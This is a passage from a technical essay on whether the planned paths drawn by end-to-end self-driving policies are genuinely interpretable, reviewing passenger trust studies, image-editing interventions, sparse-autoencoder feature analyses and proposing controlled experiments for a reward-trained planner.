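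The plans' smoothness is not evidence of learning, since the straight-line formula produces it even without training. Like the edge detector's output, the green line through the route waypoints looks convincing but involves no network.

The problem with the Amidar score applies only partly to plans. If GPM drives worse in the same situation with the same controller, the setpoints it sends to the controller must have changed. A log of the plans would record the change, although a viewer might not notice it.

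The mistake about the enemies applies fully to GPM, because it was the viewers' mistake. Someone who watches a few of GPM's drives could easily think that its plans become shorter near pedestrians, and be just as wrong. Saying that a plan bends *because* of the slower car is also attribution, even without a heat map.

### Do passengers trust the plan or understand it?

Few researchers check whether other people understand their explanations. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128, or 0.7 per cent, included a test with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search relied on titles and abstracts. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. In another survey, 17 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning had no user testing.

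Several studies have shown planned paths to people acting as passengers, and most measure trust. Trust is a willingness to rely on the car. Understanding means knowing what the car will do and, ideally, why, and a passenger can have either without the other.

In Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, participants watched a video of a drive through a busy city centre and imagined sitting in an automated car. Some saw the car's planned path as a row of arrows on the road, which the researchers had added by hand. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, used a path calculated by real planning software. Both studies used the same questions about trust:

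| | Path drawn by hand (2022) | Path from planning software (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 216 | 238 |
| Trust without the path (out of 5) | 3.54 | 3.41 |
| Trust with the path (out of 5) | 3.11 | 3.71 |
| Rating of how understandable the car was | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Rating of how clear the car's next action was | No significant effect | 4.90 without the path, 5.10 with it |

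The path lowered trust in one study and raised it in the other, while self-rated understanding hardly changed in either. The studies differed in their streets, displays, and source of the path, so it isn't clear why the effect on trust reversed.

In the earlier study, people who saw the path also thought the car was worse at recognizing road signs. The path doesn't show how well the car recognizes signs, so their general impression of the car probably affected the rating. The researchers think their results suggest that people trust automated cars too much to begin with. They may be right, but trust ratings alone can't show whether trust is too high.

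In the later study, a person drove the car, and software calculated the "planned" path afterwards from the recorded sensor data. The path had no influence on the car's movements, but it still raised participants' trust in the car, and none of them mentioned a mismatch. The researchers believe that the path differed only slightly from the real drive.

Colley and colleagues note that testing whether a display helps people trust a car by the right amount requires varying how good the car is. Researchers could show half of the participants a good planner's plans and the other half a bad planner's. A useful display would raise trust in the good planner and lower it in the bad one.

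In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used an optimization program to adjust 16 display settings, including whether to show the planned path and how large and transparent to make it. The program based its adjustments on people's ratings of trust, safety, mental effort and similar qualities. In a three-day online study with 74 participants, continued optimization improved all the ratings. This is a sensible way to design a display that people like, but the program would hide an accurate plan if people gave higher ratings without it, because none of the ratings depends on whether the plan is accurate.

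Ratings are an imperfect measure even of trust. A 2019 driving study, *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, found that the trust people reported did not match the trust they showed in their behaviour.

### Can people predict the policy?

A more direct way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict what it will do. Researchers call this simulatability, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and predict what the model will do when the input changes.

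Because a plan is already the policy's output, forward simulation can only test whether people read the drawing correctly, for example whether they know that GPM's points are setpoints. Counterfactual simulation tests whether they understand the policy. For example, after seeing the car pass a slower vehicle, people might have to predict the car's path if that vehicle were gone or if another were coming the other way.

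Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people predict what a system will do. Gyevnar and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations help more than explanations that only name a cause. Their example is an experiment by Celar and Byrne on a program that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. One counterfactual explanation was that a driver would have been under the limit after three units of alcohol. Such a program follows a simple rule, and Gyevnar and colleagues doubt that the advantage extends to self-driving cars. A plan also contains no counterfactual, since it shows one path for one scene.

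In driving, CW-Net's explanations also improved people's predictions, but they named a cue, such as a stopped vehicle, which GPM's plans do not.

This kind of test also needs a comparison with people who see only the traffic, because people can predict much of what a car does from their own experience. If they are right 78 per cent of the time, and people who also see GPM's plans are right 80 per cent of the time, the plans have added almost nothing. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a suitable design for language models, in which people make predictions before and after seeing the explanations.

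Such studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations, so a correct prediction does not show that the explanation helped.

### What looking at plans is good for

Inspection is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A single plan that runs into a wall proves that something is wrong, however the viewer came across it. If 10 per cent of plans have a visible fault, 20 randomly chosen pictures have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one faulty plan, and an engineer can look through 20 pictures in a few minutes.

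An engineer who wants to find faults should also look first at drives that ended in a crash, or at moments when the car replaced its plan several times in a row. These cases are useful for finding out what goes wrong, but they would be a bad sample for estimating how often plans are readable.

Inspection can also suggest explanations to test. Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps for exploration, and their own three hypotheses came from watching the agents play. They suggest writing down which objects seem to matter, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should follow. For GPM, a hypothesis might be that pedestrians matter, that the policy has learned to detect them and that it therefore plans to drive more slowly near them.

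The next step can also take little work. The recorded frames alone gave Atrey and colleagues good reason to doubt their idea about the enemies before they moved any of them. An engineer who suspects that GPM slows down for pedestrians could take 1,000 logged plans and compare the setpoint distances with and without a pedestrian within ten metres, at similar speeds and on similar stretches of road. If the distances don't differ, a special test scene is probably not worth building.

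## What do experiments that change the input or the network add?

Even if GPM's logged plans are shorter near pedestrians, the pedestrians may not be the reason, because they gather at crossings and junctions, where a car that ignored them would also slow down. Testing this requires removing a pedestrian from a scene, keeping everything else the same, and running the policy again. A longer plan would show that the pedestrian had shortened the original one.

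Researchers call such a change an intervention. They can edit the input, such as the camera image, or change activations inside the network. Either way, the explanation has to predict the result beforehand. If a policy brakes because the light is red, its plan should stop at the line when an edit turns a green light red, even if the lane ahead is empty. Policy B from the earlier example, which brakes only for the stopped car in front, would drive on.

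It isn't enough that the plan moves, because an edit can leave blurred patches or change something else by accident. A good test therefore includes a second edit that should make no difference, and compares how far each edit moves the plan. A common measure is the average distance between two plans X and Y,

D(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ ‖xₜ − yₜ‖

where xₜ and yₜ are the positions that the two plans give for the same moment, and n is the number of moments. If removing a pedestrian moves the plan by 0.5 metres and repainting a parked car moves it by 0.1, the pedestrian probably matters. If repainting the parked car moves it by a metre, the 0.5 metres mean very little.

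### Turning a green light red

Gagvani and colleagues tested a planner they had built, both by changing its input and by changing its network. The planner receives one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route command (straight, left or right). It generates 50 candidate five-second paths and chooses the one with the best predicted score. In each of 250,000 scenes, training moved the five candidates nearest to the human driver's recorded path closer to it.

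A detector first listed the objects in each scene. A language model then proposed a suitable change, such as adding a pedestrian at a crossing, and an image-editing model made the change. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. A green light became red in 193 of them, a red light became green in 95, a pedestrian appeared in 145 and a stop sign appeared in 46. The planner received the same past motion and route command with the edited image as with the original, so only the image could account for a different plan.

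In one printed example, changing the traffic lights from green to red changed the chosen plan from driving on to stopping fully. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the plan.

It is less clear how reliably the planner responds to such edits, because Gagvani and colleagues do not report how many of the 193 red-light edits made it stop. They show some failures. In one, the image editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted several parked cars, so the missing cars could have changed the plan. In another, a clearly visible stop sign shortened the plan only slightly.

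In *SparseWAM* (2026), two people checked every edited driving image to make sure that the intended change was complete, that the road, the viewpoint and the other road users had stayed the same, and that the image looked real.

### Pedestrians matter less than lighting

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published planners, all trained at least partly by imitation, with much stronger controls. The main edit removed a pedestrian near the car's path. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image, but in only 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. To measure the effect of editing traces, the researchers also pasted similar patches onto empty road. These had only 5 to 17 per cent of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

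For comparison, the researchers made the same images look as if they had been taken at night. The detector still found 90 per cent of the pedestrians, so the right plan should hardly have changed. But darkening the images moved every planner's plans further than removing the pedestrian did. On one set of scenes, removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 23 to 47 per cent as far as darkening did. A careful driver might slow down a little at night, but three planners planned to go faster, one by 37 per cent.

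Yang and colleagues then checked whether the plans moved in a useful direction. They selected cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where the pedestrian was about to walk. Including the pedestrian in the input both moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these 787 cases (1.9 per cent).

Most of these cases used false speeds. The cars were mostly standing still in the recordings, so Yang and colleagues also set the planners' speed input to four or eight metres per second. These inputs are odd, but the rate was the same with the recorded speeds, one case in 53.

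Some of the planners were safe anyway. DiffusionDrive, for example, rarely hit the pedestrian because it typically planned to go only half as far as the human driver did. Someone looking at its short plans would probably think it had detected the pedestrian and was slowing down in response.

Other planners do respond to small cues. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) reports that adding brake lights and indicators to the other vehicles changed the tested car's behaviour in about a quarter of 288 simulated scenarios. So an end-to-end policy can use the flashing indicator that a pipeline's boxes leave out. Tiny early differences can grow in closed-loop runs like these, so interpreting the result also requires knowing how often two runs with identical lights differ.

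### What a sparse autoencoder does

Edited images can show that a red light affects the plan, but not how the network gets from one to the other. Single activations are hard to interpret because a policy represents far more things, such as red lights, than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes parts of many of them, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains.

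A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. It works as follows:

1. The finished driving network runs on many scenes, and a program saves the activations of one layer each time. For one scene, this is a list x of d numbers.
2. An encoder turns x into a list z of m features and sets all but the k largest to zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations from the features that are left. Each feature has its own direction, which is a fixed list of d numbers. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its feature and adds up the results.
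4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the rebuilt list x̂ as close as possible to x.
5. A researcher looks at the scenes in which a feature is highest and gives the feature a name.

If W is the encoder's table of weights and V contains the features' directions, the calculation is

z = TopK(Wx), x̂ = Vz, minimise ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or 2 times the third. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder has to use the third. Most things that matter in driving are absent from most scenes, so researchers hope that describing each scene with only a few features will give each thing its own feature.

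The name in the last step is a guess. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reported that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features even for networks with random weights.

### What the features follow

Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the planner generates its candidate paths. The autoencoder had 384 features for 384 activations, so it lacked the surplus of features that the method normally relies on. Up to 24 features could be active at once.

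Many features tended to be active in the same scenes, and they formed four groups. One group was most active when the route command was "left" and one when it was "right". The other two were most active when it was "straight", one at low speed and one at high speed. When Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active group, they recovered the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

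This is weak evidence of understanding. The planner had received the route command as an input, so the result shows only that the command was still present in the last layer. Guessing "straight" every time would have been right in between 78 and 89 per cent of scenes, a range implied by the average accuracy of 98.3 per cent and the separate accuracies of 99.8 for straight, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right. The two speed groups are no more surprising, since the planner also received the car's past motion.

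A better experiment measured how much the features depend on the image. Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images with each of the three route commands and with two versions of the past motion, one standing still and one cruising at about six metres per second. They then divided up the variance of the features, a measure of how much the features differed between these 54,000 runs:

| Source of the variation | Share |
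|---|---|
| Route command alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route command and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

"In combination" means that the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a red light might change the features more when the car is moving than when it is stopped.

The image played some part in about a third of the variation. The easy inputs dominate, but the planner does not simply pass them on. The exact shares depend on the test's design. Past motion would almost certainly have explained less if its two versions had been cruising at five and six metres per second. The shares also do not show how much the plan depends on each input.

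### Turning features up

Gagvani and colleagues used a method called steering to test which features affect the plan. They increased one feature's value at a time, let the decoder rebuild the activations and ran the rest of the planner on the result. They found that some features do control the plan. Increasing the most reliable braking feature made the planner brake harder in all 64 scenes they tried.

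That still doesn't show that the features are labeled correctly. If a feature represents a red light, its activation should rise when an edit turns the light red, and raising its activation directly should make the planner brake. Gagvani and colleagues compared these two effects for the features that responded most to red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians.

The directions matched in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between the sizes of the two effects was 0.172, so how strongly a feature responded to the edit accounted for only about 3 per cent (0.172²) of the variation in how much it made the planner brake. The effects seem weak, although Gagvani and colleagues call them "moderate in magnitude".

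The planner may still use the red light. An edit changes many features at once, and the braking may come from their combination. Raising a single feature can also produce activations that never occur in normal driving. But the result is a problem for anyone who explains a plan by listing the active features.

Correlations in unedited scenes can also mislead. For 270 features, Gagvani and colleagues checked whether a feature that tends to be active when plans curve more also makes plans curve more when someone raises it. The correlation and the effect had the same direction for only 40 per cent of the features, so naming features after the plans they accompany would have been wrong about curvature more often than right. For braking, the agreement was 57 per cent.

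A small additional network that used the autoencoder's features chose paths that were 3.44 per cent closer to the human driver's. With the raw activations instead, its paths were 2.74 per cent closer, so most of the gain did not depend on the autoencoder.

### Switching features off

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) tried to improve a planner by suppressing features that seemed to cause errors. They used GTRS, the winner of a driving challenge, introduced in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025). GTRS rates each candidate path separately on collisions, progress, traffic lights and several other criteria.

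GTRS did not learn from reward alone either. It builds on the planner in *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which learned from both human paths and a rule-based program that scores paths. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), the ZTRS paper, says that such planners "still rely heavily on the imitation of human trajectories".

Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on the activations just before GTRS rates the paths. To find out what a feature does, they replaced its value with its average and measured how the ratings changed. One feature seemed to have a bad influence on several ratings, and two others were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and tested the planner on NAVSIM, the benchmark that Navtest belongs to. All scores are out of 1:

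| Score | With the autoencoder | With three features also set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding collisions at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time to a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner scored 0.524 overall. Adding the autoencoder lowered the score slightly because it never rebuilds the activations exactly, but the version without the three features still scored higher than the original.

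Motzkus and Bernhard do not report what happens when three randomly chosen features are set to zero instead. This control seems important because the score evidently changes a lot when the activations change a little. They trained five autoencoders of the same type in different sizes, and inserting them with every feature left on gave overall scores between 0.418 and 0.552. The best of these also beat the original planner. Many other changes could therefore have produced an improvement of 0.096.

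The planner may also have scored higher only because it drove more slowly. Its progress fell by 16 per cent, and a plan that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road. One could test this by making the original planner favour shorter paths until its progress fell by the same amount. If its overall score rose just as much, the improvement would not be specific to the three features.

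Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the three features stand for, so their experiment tests a repair more than it tests an explanation that a person could understand.

Motzkus and Bernhard also found that features active when there is a car ahead influenced the rating for obeying traffic lights, which is more informative about the planner's reasons. They suspect that GTRS learned to associate a close car ahead with junctions and lights, which would make it partly like policy B. The benchmark could hardly have revealed this, since the traffic-light score was 0.999 with and without the three features. Their analysis used only the ten scenes in which each feature was most active, so removing the car ahead from images of red lights would be a useful test of this explanation.

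In a much cruder intervention, Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's image from another planner, iPad, and the features they were studying did not change. The planner was apparently not using the rear camera, although a diagram of iPad would show it.

### Policies trained by reward alone

No published experiment seems to have edited the images or features of a driving planner trained by reward alone and then examined the plans it draws. The closest studies use policies that receive the scene as numbers and output one action at a time.

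*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an input test using 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, the behaviour changed in only one scene.

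The test gives no sign that the policy used the line where the car on the side road waited. That makes sense, because the reward had no penalty for crossing a line. Someone who only watched the car wait would naturally conclude that it was obeying the line.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained two probes on a reward-trained policy. One read where a nearby vehicle would be in one to four seconds, and the other read where the policy's own car would be. The researchers then altered the policy's activations for the nearby vehicle, for example so that its predicted path crossed the car's own. The car's decoded plan changed in a sensible way in 37 of 58 cases.

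This suggests that the policy's expectations about other vehicles influence its own plan. However, Jeon and colleagues measured the effect with a probe rather than by letting the car drive on. The probe divides the surroundings into squares 12.5 metres wide, so it misses small changes. They show a few examples with random edits but give no success rate for them. This makes 37 out of 58 hard to judge, because random edits worked about a third of the time in some tests in the Sokoban study.

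Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles from the scenes, which should make driving easier. When all of them were gone, both the reward-trained policy and an imitation-trained one left the road more often. They conclude that the policies partly depend on other vehicles in a way unrelated to avoiding them. The policies may use traffic as a clue to where the road goes, or empty streets may have been rare in training.

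### How to test plans learned from reward

All of these experiments could be done with GPM, and some would be easier than with real images. CARLA can render the same moment with and without the slower car, which avoids the problems of blurred patches and deleted parked cars.

The researchers should first write down which scenes they will use and what result would count as failure. Yang and colleagues did this before checking whether results from Boston held in Singapore. Three of their seven predictions failed, and they reported all three.

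One could test whether the car does what the plan shows by drawing 500 moments at random, each from a different drive, and comparing the car's real path with the one a simulation predicts from GPM's setpoints. The baseline would be a path that continues at the car's present speed and rate of turn. Both will be nearly right on a straight road, so the useful comparisons are at moments when the car starts, stops or turns. If GPM's predicted path is no closer to the real one than the baseline is at those moments, the plans are not readable, because even a perfect reader could not tell from them what the car is about to do.

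**Can people use the plan?** Two groups of readers, one with GPM's plan and one without it, would say what the car will do next in randomly drawn scenes. Most scenes should again involve a choice that the route leaves open. With 400 predictions per group and about 80 per cent of them correct, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat wider, because each reader makes several predictions. A gain of ten points would be convincing. If the researchers had set ten points as the minimum and found a gain of two, that would count against readability, however sensible the plans look.

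To test whether the plan depends on what it seems to depend on, researchers would change the image but keep the route waypoints, the car's speed and its previous action the same. They could remove the slower car or turn a light red, and compare the effect with that of repainting a parked car or changing the time of day. With the random noise switched off, they should compare newly generated plans, because GPM often keeps its old plan for a while, which would hide the effect of the edit.

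The explanation that GPM's plan bends because of the slower car is not faithful if removing that car moves the plan no further than repainting a parked car does, or if the removal straightens the plan in only about half of the scenes. In 100 scenes, chance alone would usually produce between 40 and 60 matches, so a match rate of 61 per cent, like the one in the steering experiment, would barely pass.

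If moving the waypoints changes GPM's plan and editing the image hardly does, GPM is mostly copying the route it was given. The plan could still be readable, since it would show a passenger where the car is about to turn. But any explanation of the plan that mentions the traffic or the shape of the road would be wrong.

To test whether reward made the plans readable, the researchers would retrain GPM without the straight-line formula, without the jerk penalty, without interpolation between anchor points, and without all three. They would train each of these four versions and the original five times, for a total of 25 runs. If the stripped-down versions drive equally well but readers can no longer use their plans, the claim that readable plans emerge from reward fails.

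**Are plan labels better?** The last comparison needs a planner with the same network and sensors that learns from recorded paths, such as those of CARLA's autopilot. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* makes a similar comparison by training the same planner once through self-play and once by imitation. In one example from the paper, both versions start near the edge of the road. The self-play version plans a slow turn back towards its lane, while the imitation version drifts off the road. One example is weak evidence, but using the same planner for both is the right approach.

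For GPM, both planners' outputs should appear as predicted positions, so that the labelled planner doesn't have an advantage just because its points are easier to understand. If readers then predict the labelled planner clearly better, and both planners drive about equally well, labels provide some readability that reward does not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more data could improve the quality of GPM's plans.

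The labelled planner should also be tested on the edited images. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it could easily respond more to the lighting than to a pedestrian. If it did, a poor result for GPM would not show that training by reward caused the problem.
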